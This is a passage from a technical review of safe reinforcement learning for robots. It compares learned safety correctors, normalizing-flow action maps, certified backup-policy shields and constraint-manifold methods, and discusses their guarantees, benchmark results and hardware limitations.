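Correcting networks predate FAITH. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022) introduced SEditor, which trains two networks together. One proposes actions for the task, and the other, the safety editor, adds an adjustment that can override the proposal completely if necessary. SEditor needs no prior model of safety and no separate phase of data collection.

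SEditor can measure a correction by the reward it loses instead of its size:

max{0, task value of the proposal − task value of the edited action}.

Even a large edit incurs no penalty if it does not reduce task performance. This addresses a weakness of projection, which chose (0.5, 0.5) in the earlier two-motor example. An editor with accurate value estimates would choose the better safe action, (0.1, 0.9). FAITH still uses the squared distance and relies on the task policy to adapt its proposals.

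Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on 12 navigation tasks and two racing tasks, with nine seeds each. They allowed one violation per 2,000 steps on average, and the weight on safety rose whenever violations exceeded this target. On four of the tasks, SEditor had up to 200 times fewer violations than unconstrained training, with a similar success rate. They combined performance and compliance into one score, where 1 means meeting the target and matching the unconstrained policy's performance. SEditor averaged 1.10, and the best alternative, a single network of twice the usual size, averaged 0.67.

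How a correction was measured made little difference in navigation. In racing, measuring it by squared distance greatly reduced the return, and on the track with obstacles the policy barely learned. A version that output a whole new action instead of an adjustment did clearly worse in navigation. Most proposed actions there are safe, so an editor that adjusts the proposal usually only has to learn to output zero.

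One violation per 2,000 steps was a strict target for a method that starts with no knowledge of danger. At that rate, a robot running at 50 Hz would still commit a violation every 40 seconds on average. Yu and colleagues say that some violations are unavoidable during exploration in their setting, and suggest using it for training in simulation or protected surroundings.

### Scaling the action down

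Elnagdi (2026), in *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bonn, gives the correcting network less freedom. It multiplies each component of the action by its own factor ρ between 0 and 1. The loss is

β × predicted cost of the scaled action − λ × (sum of log ρ over all components),

where β and λ are fixed weights. The logarithm makes the loss grow without limit as a factor approaches zero. Without it, the network could minimize the cost by stopping the robot altogether.

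The main tests used simulated walking, running and swimming robots that incurred a cost whenever they moved too fast. This suits the method, since weaker motor commands usually mean lower speed. The thesis reports up to 126 times fewer violations than earlier methods, but that figure comes from a comparison with one of the weaker methods on a single task. The results were more modest against SEditor, a more similar method. With SAC as the learning algorithm, SEditor accumulated 16 times as much cost as Elnagdi's method on the four-legged Ant, 1.7 to 1.9 times as much on three other robots, and about half as much on Walker2d. Elnagdi's method earned higher returns than SEditor on all but the swimming task. Each result is an average of three runs.

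Training on the humanoid, the most complex robot, failed to converge with a single factor for the whole action instead of a separate factor for each motor. The other robots did about as well either way. The strongest noise on sensors and motors raised the total cost over a million training steps from 412 to 849 and lowered the return from 2,571 to 1,510, a larger effect than the thesis's description of stable performance suggests.

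Scaling can only protect a robot if smaller actions are safer. In the cart's usual state, scaling can turn a proposal of 1 into 0.0525. But after one step of coasting, the cart has to brake at −0.941 or harder, and no factor between 0 and 1 turns a positive acceleration into braking. If the policy proposes full braking, scaling can only weaken it. Elnagdi acknowledges this limit, citing a drone that needs thrust to stay in the air and a legged robot that needs speed to clear a gap. Elnagdi also describes the resulting safety as soft and advises against the method where even one violation in training would be catastrophic.

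### Maps that land inside the safe set

The correctors so far start from an action that may be unsafe. The policy can instead pick a latent action, which is a point in a simple region such as a square, and a normalizing flow maps it to a safe motor command. A normalizing flow is a neural network that computes an invertible function, so different latent actions always lead to different commands, which avoids action aliasing.

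In FlowPG, Brahmanage and colleagues train the flow on examples of valid actions, then freeze it while the policy learns. They tested it on constraints with known formulas, such as limits on motor power. The flow mapped between 85.56 and 99.98 percent of randomly chosen latent actions to valid actions, depending on the task. When the flow outputs an invalid action, a solver projects it onto the valid set, so compliance still depends on the solver.

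A flow can also fail to reach some valid actions. Brahmanage and colleagues measured this by running the flow backward, which is possible because it is invertible. The policy could reach about 98 percent of the valid actions on the two-motor Reacher, but only 78 to 84 percent on the other tasks. If the best action is unreachable, the result of Oh and colleagues that a safeguard need not reduce the achievable return no longer applies.

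Collecting valid examples is difficult when few actions are valid. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2025) trains a flow, CV-Flow, without such examples. One part of its loss penalizes each output by 1,000 times the amount by which it violates the constraint, and the other favors spreading the outputs over as large a region as possible. Together they encourage the flow to fill the valid set without leaving it.

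The table shows how often the executed action needed a projection during training on four of the eight tasks with known constraints. The first method uses projection alone, with SAC and a penalty for violations.

| Task | Projection alone | FlowPG | CV-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, disk-shaped constraint | 16.47% | 0.03% | 1.70% |
| Reacher, nonconvex constraint | 97.03% | 24.79% | 0.01% |
| Hopper, limit on total power | 3.25% | 4.93% | 0.25% |
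| HalfCheetah | 46.66% | 61.10% | 5.04% |

CV-Flow needed the fewest projections of any method on six of the eight tasks, with similar returns. It trained about ten times as fast as the projection methods on the two tasks with nonconvex constraints, and at a similar speed on the others.

FlowPG's result on HalfCheetah suggests that high average accuracy does not ensure valid commands during training. In the original tests, more than 97 percent of random latent actions on HalfCheetah led to valid commands, yet here 61 percent of the commands in training were invalid. The constraints may not be identical, but such a gap can also be expected because a policy favors the latent actions that earn the most reward, which may well lie where the flow is least accurate.

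The flow also depends on a correct description of the constraint, because mapping an action into the predicted safe set cannot correct an error in the prediction. Brahmanage and colleagues tested CV-Flow on the ball and spaceship tasks of Dalal and colleagues, with the same kind of learned one-step model. In the two spaceship tasks, violations remained at 12.06 and 10.78 percent even after projection, compared with 13.60 to 91.74 percent for the alternatives.

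### A corrector for a robot hand

The most extensive hardware test of a learned corrector used a robot hand with 16 joints. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained the hand to move objects such as a wineglass and a lightbulb into new positions without dropping them. They adapted the corrector from ResSafe, a method for humanoid robots. They trained the task policy first, froze it, and then trained a second network to add adjustments to its actions.

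This corrector uses reinforcement learning itself, and its objective looks further ahead than a projection does. For each step until the object falls, it earns

1 / (1 + w × average squared adjustment per joint).

A step without adjustment receives a reward of 1, and every step after a drop receives 0. At w = 0.5, a typical adjustment of 15 percent of the action limit reduces that step's reward by only about 1 percent, so the corrector gets more total reward by adjusting many actions slightly if this keeps the object in the hand longer. ResSafe instead subtracts the penalty from 1, so the reward can become negative, and ending the episode early can then increase the total. Chuang and colleagues also vary w during training and give it to the network as an input, so an operator can later change how strongly the corrector intervenes without retraining the network.

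The real hand ran for 13.3 hours, with four objects in six orientations. Each row of the table covers 1,200 goals. If a run had no drops, its time to the first drop counts as 500 seconds.

| Sensing and safeguard | Goals reached | Drops | Mean time to first drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture, no corrector | 95.2% | 16 | 334 s |
| Motion capture, corrector | 91.5% | 4 | 465 s |
| Wrist camera, no corrector | 71.8% | 88 | 228 s |
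| Wrist camera, corrector | 66.7% | 46 | 354 s |

With motion capture, the corrector reduced drops from one every 12.5 minutes to one every 50 minutes. It reached fewer goals partly because it does not receive the goal as an input and is not rewarded for reaching it. With the camera, 40 of the 46 remaining drops involved the wineglass, whose position the camera-based policy often estimated incorrectly. In each 50 ms control step, the motion-capture policy took 5 ms and the corrector added about 0.6 ms.

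Chuang and colleagues also compared the corrector in simulation, using the rubber duck, with safeguards that consult a safety critic at every step. The corrector cut the drop rate from 9.1 to 4.5 percent, while the share of goals reached fell only from 92.1 to 91.3 percent. A safeguard that searched for a nearby acceptable action had a similar drop rate, 4.8 percent, but reached only 82.0 percent of the goals. Switching to a backup policy did worse on both measures. The researchers suggest that many drops are hard to foresee because an object that looks secure can slip after a barely visible finger movement. The critic-based safeguards intervene only after detecting danger, whereas the corrector makes every action a little safer.

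When the arm swung the hand around, the object stayed in place in 38 of 40 trials with the corrector and 32 without it. But the corrector lowered the success rate when the hand had to pick up objects from a table or screw in the lightbulb, tasks that neither network was trained on. The hand set the duck upright in seven of ten trials without the corrector and three of ten with it. Each corrector works with only one object and one task policy, but training a new one takes only about four hours.

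### Small errors at the edge of the safe set

A projection safeguard with an exact constraint and solver never executes an unsafe action when a safe one exists. A network that is almost as accurate can still do so. Suppose a corrector outputs 0.10 for the cart in its usual state instead of 0.0525. The error is less than 3 percent of the acceleration range, but p + v²/2 becomes

0.995 + 0.095 × 0.10 + 0.005 × 0.10² ≈ 1.0046,

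so the cart can no longer stop in time. Even perfect braking from then on would carry it 0.0046 past the limit.

A margin moves the target away from the edge. With δ = 0.005, the predicted stopping point may be at most 0.995, and the corrector's target is a = 0. If the corrector makes the same error and outputs 0.0475, the cart is still safe. In this state, the margin keeps the cart safe after any single error of up to 0.0525.

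Repeated errors can use up the same margin. After one step of coasting, only full braking keeps the predicted stopping point at 0.995. If the network outputs −0.95 instead of −1 at every later step, the cart stops at 1.016. A margin of about 0.021 would allow for this error, but the cart would have to brake at −0.17 in the usual state, where it could safely have coasted. FAITH's clipping makes this error less likely, since any output below −1 becomes full braking.

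As with a critic, the margin has to exceed the largest error, but tests usually measure the average. Suppose the average error over 10,000 test states is 0.001, about one-fiftieth of the error that the margin of 0.005 covers. The network could still be exactly right in 9,900 of these states and wrong by 0.1 in the other 100. If such states were as common in operation as in the test, the cart would reach one about every ten seconds, and a single unsafe output near the limit is enough to cause a violation.

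Training has the same weakness because the loss is also an average. Suppose the network cannot tell a group of similar cart states apart, and the highest safe acceleration is slightly below 0.0525 in a few of them. Lowering the output makes the correction larger in every state of the group but reduces the harm only in those few. With λ = 1,000, leaving the output unsafe in those few states gives a lower loss if they make up less than about 2 percent of the group. A larger λ lowers this percentage but never brings it to zero.

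The robot at the pillar can safely steer by 0.5 to either side, so a good corrector should leave both actions unchanged. But an ordinary neural network's output changes continuously with its input, so a network that leaves both unchanged must steer straight into the pillar for some proposal between them. Projection avoids this because its output jumps from one side to the other. Training can make the dangerous range of proposals very narrow, but removing it requires either a network that always passes on the same side or a separate rule that makes the jump. A normalizing flow has the same problem if its outputs cover both sides.

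A hard guarantee would require a bound on the corrector's error for every state and proposed action, and another on the error of the critic that defined the safe actions. FAITH has neither bound. Zhang and colleagues attribute its lack of a formal guarantee to discounting in the critic, the finite weight and learning errors.

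## Certified safeguards with learned parts

A safeguard with learned parts can still have a hard guarantee if the network's mistakes can only make the safeguard stricter. Bastani's model predictive shielding already works this way when part of its backup policy is learned. Several methods from 2026 apply the same principle to projection, learned constraints, and models and safe sets estimated from data. The proof then depends on the check and its assumptions about the robot.

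### A backup policy that needs no certificate

PS2-RL, a method by Yun and colleagues, starts from a small base set that engineers can certify with standard mathematics. They pick a condition the robot can hold, such as hovering for a drone or driving straight for a car. The dynamics are nearly linear close to that condition, and a linear feedback controller provably keeps the robot inside a sufficiently small ellipsoid around it.

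A safeguard built on this ellipsoid alone would hardly let the robot move. PS2-RL therefore trains a network to steer the robot from farther away into the base set, where the linear controller takes over. The training reward is 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, and an episode ends at arrival or at a violation. With a discount factor β, a safe arrival after N steps has a return of βᴺ and a failure has a return of 0, so the network learns to arrive safely and quickly.

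The network and the linear controller together form the backup policy, which stays fixed from then on. The designer chooses a horizon T. A state belongs to the enlarged safe set if a simulation of the backup policy from that state breaks no limit and ends in the base set at time T. The program does not need to compute the whole set, because it only simulates from the robot's current state.

The enlarged set is control-invariant whatever the network has learned. If the robot starts in the set and follows the backup policy for a moment, the rest of the simulated path is still safe and ends in the base set, where the linear controller can hold the robot indefinitely. The proof uses only this simulated path. If the network steers badly from some state, so that the path is unsafe or does not reach the base set, that state is excluded. Poor training therefore shrinks the set but does not invalidate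 the proof.

In the cart example, the safeguard keeps the cart safe with each of three backup policies, but the speed it allows depends on the policy. Let the base set be the states of rest with p at most 1, and let the horizon be long enough for the cart to stop. With a backup policy that brakes fully, the cart may travel at up to 1 when it is at p = 0.5. If the learned policy brakes at half strength, the cart needs twice the distance to stop, so the safeguard lowers the top speed at that position to 0.71. If the policy accelerates instead of braking, no simulation of a moving cart succeeds, and the cart has to stay at rest.

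### Keeping the backup available

While the robot works on its task, a projection keeps it inside the enlarged set. The safeguard simulates the backup policy from the current state and records the safety margin at many points along the path. It also calculates how each point would shift if the current state changed slightly. If the dynamics are control-affine, the rate of change of each margin is linear in the action, so each point adds one barrier condition of the usual form. With these conditions and another that keeps the end of the path in the base set, the projection is a QP.

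Earlier researchers developed this construction as backup control barrier functions, usually with a hand-designed backup policy. The construction removes the need to guess a barrier. For the cart with full braking as its backup, the smallest margin along the simulated path is 1 − p − v²/2, the same barrier we derived earlier from physics.

It also solves the problem of the empty safe action set. If the robot follows its backup policy, the position predicted for each future moment doesn't change, so none of those margins shrinks. The backup action therefore always satisfies the constraints inside the enlarged set, and it also respects the motor limits.

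PS2-RL makes this projection the last layer of the task policy and trains through it. Yun and colleagues prove that this policy is safe from every starting state in the enlarged set, however well or badly the task network is trained. They also prove that such policies can approximate any continuous policy that meets the constraints, provided the underlying network is flexible enough. Like the theorem of Oh and colleagues, this result does not guarantee that training will find a good policy.

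The safety proof still needs several assumptions:

- The program knows the dynamics exactly, and they are deterministic and control-affine.
- The robot starts in the enlarged set.
- The dynamics and the backup path are smooth, and the controller runs fast enough.

Smoothness and speed matter because the program checks only a finite number of points on the path and holds each action until the next control step, as in the earlier cart example with κ = 10. A wrong model is more serious because the recovery path the proof relies on may not exist.

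### A unicycle and a quadrotor that must miss their targets

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL in simulation on two tasks whose reference paths leave the safe region. In the first, a unicycle, a simple vehicle model with a speed and a heading, had to stay within 1.8 m of the center of a lane while its reference path went out to 2.5 m. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state variables had to stay below a 3 m ceiling while its reference path, a vertical loop, rose to 3.5 m.

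They trained each method ten times and tested each trained policy for 1,000 episodes. The table shows the share of episodes without a violation and the typical distance from the reference path, which a safe policy cannot reduce to zero.

| Method | Unicycle: safe episodes | Unicycle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
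| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Explicit barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| High reward penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Low reward penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Cost limit, adaptive penalty | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Cost limit, constrained policy optimization | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

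Learning the backup policy instead of designing it by hand roughly halved the error because the safe set was larger. On the quadrotor, the share of task-relevant states from which the backup could recover rose from 60 to 84 percent, and near the ceiling from 35.5 to 69.3 percent. For the unicycle, the largest control-invariant set is small enough to compute on a grid. With a longer horizon, the learned set covered 98.18 percent of it in the cross-section that Yun and colleagues compared.

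Model predictive shielding also has a proof, yet it violated the limit in 2.2 percent of unicycle episodes when the controller acted only at fixed intervals. On the quadrotor, the high penalty, which has no proof, failed in only about one episode in a thousand, and its worst violation was 4 mm. On these tasks, PS2-RL's measured advantage over the high penalty is therefore mostly in tracking. The guarantee matters more during training, when a penalty alone does not stop the robot from crossing the limit.

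Removing the projection from the trained quadrotor policy lowered its safety rate to zero. Adding the projection only after training kept every episode safe but made tracking 41 to 45 percent worse. This is consistent with the earlier evidence for training with the safeguard in place.

Training the backup policy on one GPU took 14 minutes for the unicycle and 40 minutes for the quadrotor. Training the task policy took 4.35 hours for the unicycle and 12.75 hours for the quadrotor. Each decision took 0.34 ms for the unicycle and 0.62 ms for the quadrotor, a small part of a 20 ms control step. Adding two walls to the quadrotor task raised the number of constraints from 110 to 312, but a decision still took only 0.82 ms.

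In a straightforward implementation, the computation needed to calculate how the path shifts grows with the cube of the number of state variables, which is far slower than exponential growth. A 29-joint humanoid has about 70 state variables, so this part would take roughly 340 times as much computation as for the quadrotor. A humanoid's foot contacts would also break the smoothness assumption. Yun and colleagues have not yet tested PS2-RL on hardware.

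### Training a filter first and verifying it afterwards

A designer can also let a program learn the constraints and check the finished filter. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* starts from the QP of a predictive safety filter. Instead of deriving the constraints from a model, it gives them the form

Hy + Wx + b ≥ 0,

where x is the state and y the planned sequence of actions, and reinforcement learning adjusts the numbers in H, W and b. The filter earns reward for leaving actions alone and for keeping the episode going, and it pays penalties for violations and large corrections.

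To make this trainable, the method unrolls the solver by writing out ten of its iterations as the layers of a network. Each iteration consists of linear operations and a step that replaces negative values with zero, as in many ordinary networks, so training can send gradients through all ten.

The QP structure helps with verification. The designer chooses a polyhedral set of states and asks whether some state in it, combined with some nominal action, can lead outside the set at the next step. To answer this, the verifier can include the QP's optimality conditions as constraints and search for the worst combination of state, nominal action and filter output in a single optimization problem.

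For the cart, suppose the filter should keep p + v at or below 1 while the cart moves forward at speeds up to 1, and training has produced the constraint a ≤ 9(1 − p − v). This constraint forbids acceleration at the edge, where p + v = 1, but still allows coasting. In the worst case, p = 0 and v = 1, coasting raises p + v to 1.1 in one step, so the filter fails the test. With the stricter constraint a ≤ 9(1 − p − v) − v, no nominal action can raise p + v above 1.

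This search is generally nonconvex and hard to solve exactly, so the paper proposes a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer is never more optimistic than the true one. If the relaxation rules out an escape, the set is invariant under the filter. Otherwise, the filter may still be safe, but the designer has no proof.

The certificate covers only linear systems with known dynamics, so "model-free" applies only to the training. It also assumes that the QP has a solution in every state of the set and that the solver finds it exactly. The search would skip any state without a solution. As stated, the test checks where the state goes but not whether the action stays within the motor limits.

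The experiments simulated a double integrator (a version of the cart), a pole balanced on a cart, and four connected water tanks. The learned filter had no violations in 100 episodes under each tested condition. In the pole-balancing task with the strongest disturbance of the nominal actions, the unfiltered controller violated a limit in 85.31 percent of steps, and an ordinary network trained as a filter did so in 9.56 percent. The conventional predictive filter failed in this test because its QP had no solution.

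The paper measures speed in arithmetic operations rather than milliseconds. For the pole, the learned filter needed about 60,000 operations per step and the predictive filter needed 2.17 million. On the other two systems, the learned filter needed 49 and 120 times fewer operations than the predictive filter. These counts probably describe the version with ten repetitions, but the certificate requires a solver that has converged, so the fast filter may not be the one that can be verified. The paper does not report whether verification succeeded for any of the three systems, and the theorem does not cover the simulated pole because it is nonlinear. The zero violations are therefore a measured safety rate rather than a hard guarantee.

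### Learning the dynamics with Gaussian processes

Both proofs so far need the true dynamics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* estimates them from the robot's experience instead. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a normal distribution rather than a single value, with a wider spread where it has little data. The method uses it in a variant of model predictive shielding:

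1. Predict the distribution of the next state after the nominal action.
2. Carry this distribution forward under a linear backup policy for N steps, which gives an ellipsoid of likely states at each step.
3. Execute the nominal action if every ellipsoid lies in the permitted region and the last one lies in a known invariant set. Otherwise execute the backup action.

The ellipsoids are larger where data is scarce, so the shield is stricter in unfamiliar situations. The task policy can explore freely inside the learned model, where it trains on short simulated runs.

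The guarantee depends on two probabilities. If the model's error bounds are correct, a run of T steps stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the sum of the per-step risks. With a per-step risk of 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 98 percent for 200 steps and 90 percent for 1,000. The error bounds themselves are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The risk ε applies to each run separately, but if the error bounds are wrong, every run that uses the model may be unsafe.

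The theorem assumes that the dynamics are smooth, that the robot starts in the invariant set, and that the backup policy keeps it there under every possible disturbance. In most of the experiments, the backup policy came from the simulator's equations, so the dynamics were not entirely unknown. The theorem also assumes that the predicted distributions are normal. In the obstacle tasks, they failed a normality test at most of the later steps, although the deviations were small.

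The ellipsoids may also be too small for the stated risk. Their default radius is 3.82 standard deviations, which the paper equates with 99.99 percent. That figure is correct for staying on one side of a single flat boundary, but with four state variables, an ellipsoid that size contains only about 99.4 percent of a normal distribution. The shield also checks each predicted step separately, although a recovery succeeds only if every step is safe. The true bound is therefore probably weaker than the published one.

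The shielded robot had no safety violations at the end of training on any of ten simulated tasks, over five runs each. It had some early in training, before the model was accurate. On a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the method earned a reward of 91.3, compared with 85.1 for model predictive shielding with a perfect model and no noise. On a pole-balancing task that rewards moving off-center, it earned only 30.7, while an algorithm with a cost limit earned 171.0 but was safe in 81.1 percent of episodes.

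For the one-legged Hopper, the invariant set was so small that the shield replaced every action, and the robot collected the reward for staying upright without hopping forward. The researchers had also tested this set only with simulated runs, so they did not prove the theorem's premises for the Hopper.

Speed is another obstacle. With 1,000 data points, a check that looked 20 steps ahead on the pole-balancing task took 1.65 seconds, or more than 80 control steps at 50 Hz. Simulating many random futures instead was even slower, taking 35.6 seconds for 5,000 samples. Confirming a risk of 1 in 10,000 with 99 percent confidence requires about 46,000 samples.

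### Growing a safe set and testing it on fresh data

The invariant set can also come from data. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) define a set where, from every state, some policy can keep the robot inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

The method assumes a linear Markov decision process, in which the probability of each outcome is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. It learns the weights from data. The program starts with the set of all permitted states. For each state, it estimates the probability of staying in the set and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger for unfamiliar actions. It removes the states whose reduced estimate is below 1 − ε and repeats the process until the set stops changing, as when a program builds a shield's table.

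The resulting set is only a candidate, because the statistical bound holds for a set chosen before seeing the data, and the search uses the data to choose the set. The search may pick a set that looks safe because of chance errors. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore collect a second, independent dataset and use it only to test the candidate. The shield adopts the new set if every state passes again, and otherwise keeps the old one.

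If a set fails the definition, the test accepts it with probability at most 1 − η. This is weaker than saying that each accepted set is valid with probability η. Suppose η = 0.95 and the program tests 100 candidates. On average, at most five invalid ones will pass, but if only ten pass in total, half of them could be invalid. Each further update needs fresh test data and adds its own chance of error. The guarantee for an accepted set covers N steps, so the risk accumulates over a longer run.

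The independence requirement makes it hard to collect useful test data safely on a physical robot. The policy that collects the data must not depend on the current shield or on what the robot has learned so far, so the latest shield cannot protect the robot during collection. The initial safe set, which the designer has to supply anyway, could protect it, but then the robot would gather little data from the new states that the test is supposed to certify.

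Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a version of the hill-climbing car with two state variables and three actions, using a grid of 6,000 points. They trained two algorithms, DQN and SARSA, with 30 random seeds each. For each algorithm, the shield raised the number of training runs without violations from nine to all 30. The number of runs in which the car reached the goal at least once rose from 23 to 28 with DQN but fell from 23 to 20 with SARSA, probably because the shield restricted the fast swings the car needs to climb the hill.

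These runs are stronger evidence for the shielding method than for the certificate, because the experiment set the allowance for uncertainty with a tuning parameter instead of deriving it from η, and the car's dynamics may not fit the linear model exactly. The grid also limits the method to small systems, for the same reason that a shield's table does.

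## What each safeguard guarantees while a physical robot trains

An untrained policy can propose any action, so a safeguard protects a physical robot throughout training only if it works for every proposed action, starting from the first training step. The table compares the main designs by that standard.

| Safeguard | Guarantee | Main assumptions | From the first training step? | If no safe action exists |
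|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Hard, with a valid invariant set or barrier | Bounded model error, a recoverable start, a solver that answers in time | Yes, for any policy | The solver finds no solution, so a soft constraint or a backup policy has to supply the action |
| Shield | Hard, or a limit on the probability of a violation | A model that includes every possible outcome, or an accurate simulator and a working backup policy | Yes, for any policy | It executes the backup action or the least risky one, without a guarantee |
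| Safety critic | None, only a measured safety rate | Accurate predictions, even for unfamiliar states and actions | No, it first needs data about danger | It switches to a backup policy or picks the action with the lowest predicted harm |
| Learned corrector | None, only a measured safety rate | An accurate critic, and an accurate correction for every proposal | No, it has to be trained first | It outputs a compromise between a small correction and low predicted harm |
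| Mixed design (learned parts inside a certified check) | Hard if the dynamics are known, probabilistic if they are learned | Those of the check | Yes, once the learned parts are fixed and any error bounds are valid | It follows the backup policy, which is always available inside the certified set |

The guarantees of projection and shields apply only once a model exists, and building the model can be risky too. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, the model of the real quadrotor came from flights without the safeguard. A critic trained elsewhere can also safeguard the robot from its first real step, but without a proof of safety.

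With a hard guarantee, the last column matters only after an assumption has failed, but on hardware the model is never exactly right.

### What hardware does to the assumptions

Muraccioli and colleagues found that the mass in the official model file for their H1 humanoid was off by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight. They added the known missing masses and used an observer, a program that treats the remaining error as an outside force and estimates it.

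A designer who allows for model error in advance has to choose a bound on it. For the real quadrotor, the largest measured one-step prediction error was 0.1267, but the researchers set the bound at 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations, because the data contained many outliers. The choice is understandable, since a bound of 0.1267 would have made the safeguard much stricter. But the measured error had already exceeded the smaller bound, so the hard guarantee no longer applied.

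Delay makes the safeguard act on an old state. Suppose the cart is at p = 0.5 with v = 0.9, and coasts for another 50 ms before the motors receive the command of 0.0525. By then it is at p = 0.545, and after executing the command for one step it cannot stop before p = 1.045.

Sensor noise can have a similar effect. If the sensor reports a velocity of 0.85 instead of 0.9, the safeguard permits an acceleration of 0.58, and the cart then cannot stop before 1.052. Velocity is especially prone to such errors when a program calculates it from positions. If position readings are accurate to 1 mm and taken 20 ms apart, the calculated velocity can be wrong by 0.1 m/s. Averaging over more readings reduces the noise but adds delay.

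Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, tested how much avoiding collisions depends on knowing the obstacles' velocities. They simulated a robot among ten obstacles that circled at up to the robot's top speed. The robot reached its target without a collision in 90 percent of 1,000 episodes when it knew the exact velocities. Its success rate fell to 64 percent when the robot estimated the velocities from noisy positions, and to 34 percent when it treated the obstacles as stationary.

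Motion between control steps adds another error, as in the earlier cart example with κ = 10. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, bound the effect for a robot that can change its velocity instantly. After k steps of length Δt, the barrier value h satisfies

h ≥ (1 − κΔt)ᵏ h₀ − e/(κΔt),

where h₀ is the starting value, κ the constant in the barrier condition, and e the largest error from treating h as a straight line over one step. For a smoothly curved boundary, e shrinks roughly with the square of Δt. Halving the time step therefore halves the possible violation but does not remove it.

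A safeguard may command more than the motors can deliver. Liu and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm by giving their safeguard wrong values for the maximum joint speed. When the value was too low, the arm moved more slowly and generally violated fewer constraints. When it was too high, the motor controller reduced the commands to the real limit, so the arm did not execute the action the safeguard had computed as safe, and violations increased. Even with the correct value, 0.1 percent of training episodes contained a violation, mainly because the controller ran at only 50 Hz and did not track the commands perfectly.

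### Which robots learned on hardware

In most of the studies here, the policy had finished training before it controlled a real robot. Two recent ones add a safeguard to policies with a broad range of movements. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) adapts humanoid policies to an existing safeguard. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses robot-arm policies that learned by imitating people rather than by reinforcement learning.

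| Study | Robot | Where the policy learned | Safeguard while learning | Safeguard in hardware tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | KUKA arm | Simulation, then the real robot | On | On |
| *Safety Filtering While Training* | Crazyflie quadrotor | Simulation | On | On |
| Yang and colleagues | Unitree G1 humanoid | Simulation | On | Off |
| Muraccioli and colleagues | Kinova arm, Unitree H1 humanoid | Simulation | Off | On |
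| Mohnot and colleagues | Unitree G1 humanoid | Simulation | On | On |
| Huang and colleagues | Franka arm | Human demonstrations | Off | On |

Liu and colleagues kept updating the policy on the real robot. The only other systems that learned on hardware were Recovery RL's surgical robot and the laboratory device of Schäfer and colleagues, both described earlier. The remaining studies show how a safeguard performs under real physics, but their robots never executed actions proposed by an untrained policy.

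### ATACOM, which learns on the constraint surface

Liu and colleagues' method is ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold". It gives the policy a different set of actions, all of which move the robot in permitted directions, rather than correcting unsafe actions after the policy chooses them.

Suppose a limit has the form k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the robot's state. ATACOM adds a slack variable μ ≥ 0, which measures the remaining distance to the limit, and replaces the inequality with

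k(s) + μ = 0.

The combinations of state and slack that satisfy this equation form a smooth surface, the constraint manifold, and every point on it is safe. The executed command has three parts:

- a motion along the surface, which the policy chooses
- a compensation for the way the robot would drift by itself
- a pull back toward the surface, with strength λ, in case the robot has left it

In the simplest case, a robot controls its velocity directly and must not cross a wall at distance μ. ATACOM multiplies the policy's command by α/√(1 + α²), where α could be, for example, 10μ. The robot then moves at 99.5 percent of the commanded velocity at a distance of 1, 71 percent at 0.1, and 10 percent at 0.01, so in continuous time it never reaches the wall. Different commands still produce different velocities, which avoids action aliasing. One drawback is that the same factor also slows the robot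 when it backs away from the wall.

ATACOM needs a good model, but no iterative solver or backup policy. Liu and colleagues prove that the robot stays on the surface, or returns to it from nearby, if the dynamics are known and control-affine and the constraints are smooth. The proof also assumes that the robot has enough independent controls for all the limits it is touching and that its motors can deliver the required command. When disturbances are bounded, the violation is too. For example, if an unmodeled effect pushes the robot toward the wall at up to 5 cm/s and λ is 10 per second, the violation settles at no more than about 5 mm.

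A digital controller causes violations even without a disturbance. Suppose a point moves at 1 m/s along the edge of a circular area with a radius of 1 m and updates its direction 50 times per second. Each step follows a straight tangent and takes the point about 0.2 mm farther outside the circle. Without the pull back toward the surface, the point is 1 cm outside after one second, compared with 0.5 mm at 1,000 updates per second. With the pull at λ = 10, the error at 50 updates per second levels off at about 1 mm.

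*Robot reinforcement learning* (Robohub, 2021), written by ATACOM's developers, states that the method gives no safety guarantee in general and that discretization causes violations that can be made arbitrarily small but not zero. ATACOM can enforce limits at each time step but cannot plan ahead for things the robot does not control. In the article's example, a group of predators traps prey that avoids each of them at every step. In the simulation with ten moving obstacles, some collisions likewise happened when several obstacles were close and no available action avoided them all.

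ATACOM replaces the projection step, but the designer still has to find an invariant set, defined by constraints that the motors can satisfy. If the policy controls acceleration, as on the cart, ATACOM also has to limit the velocity, for example by v ≤ c(1 − p). The constant c has to suit the brakes, like λ in the earlier joint-limit barrier.

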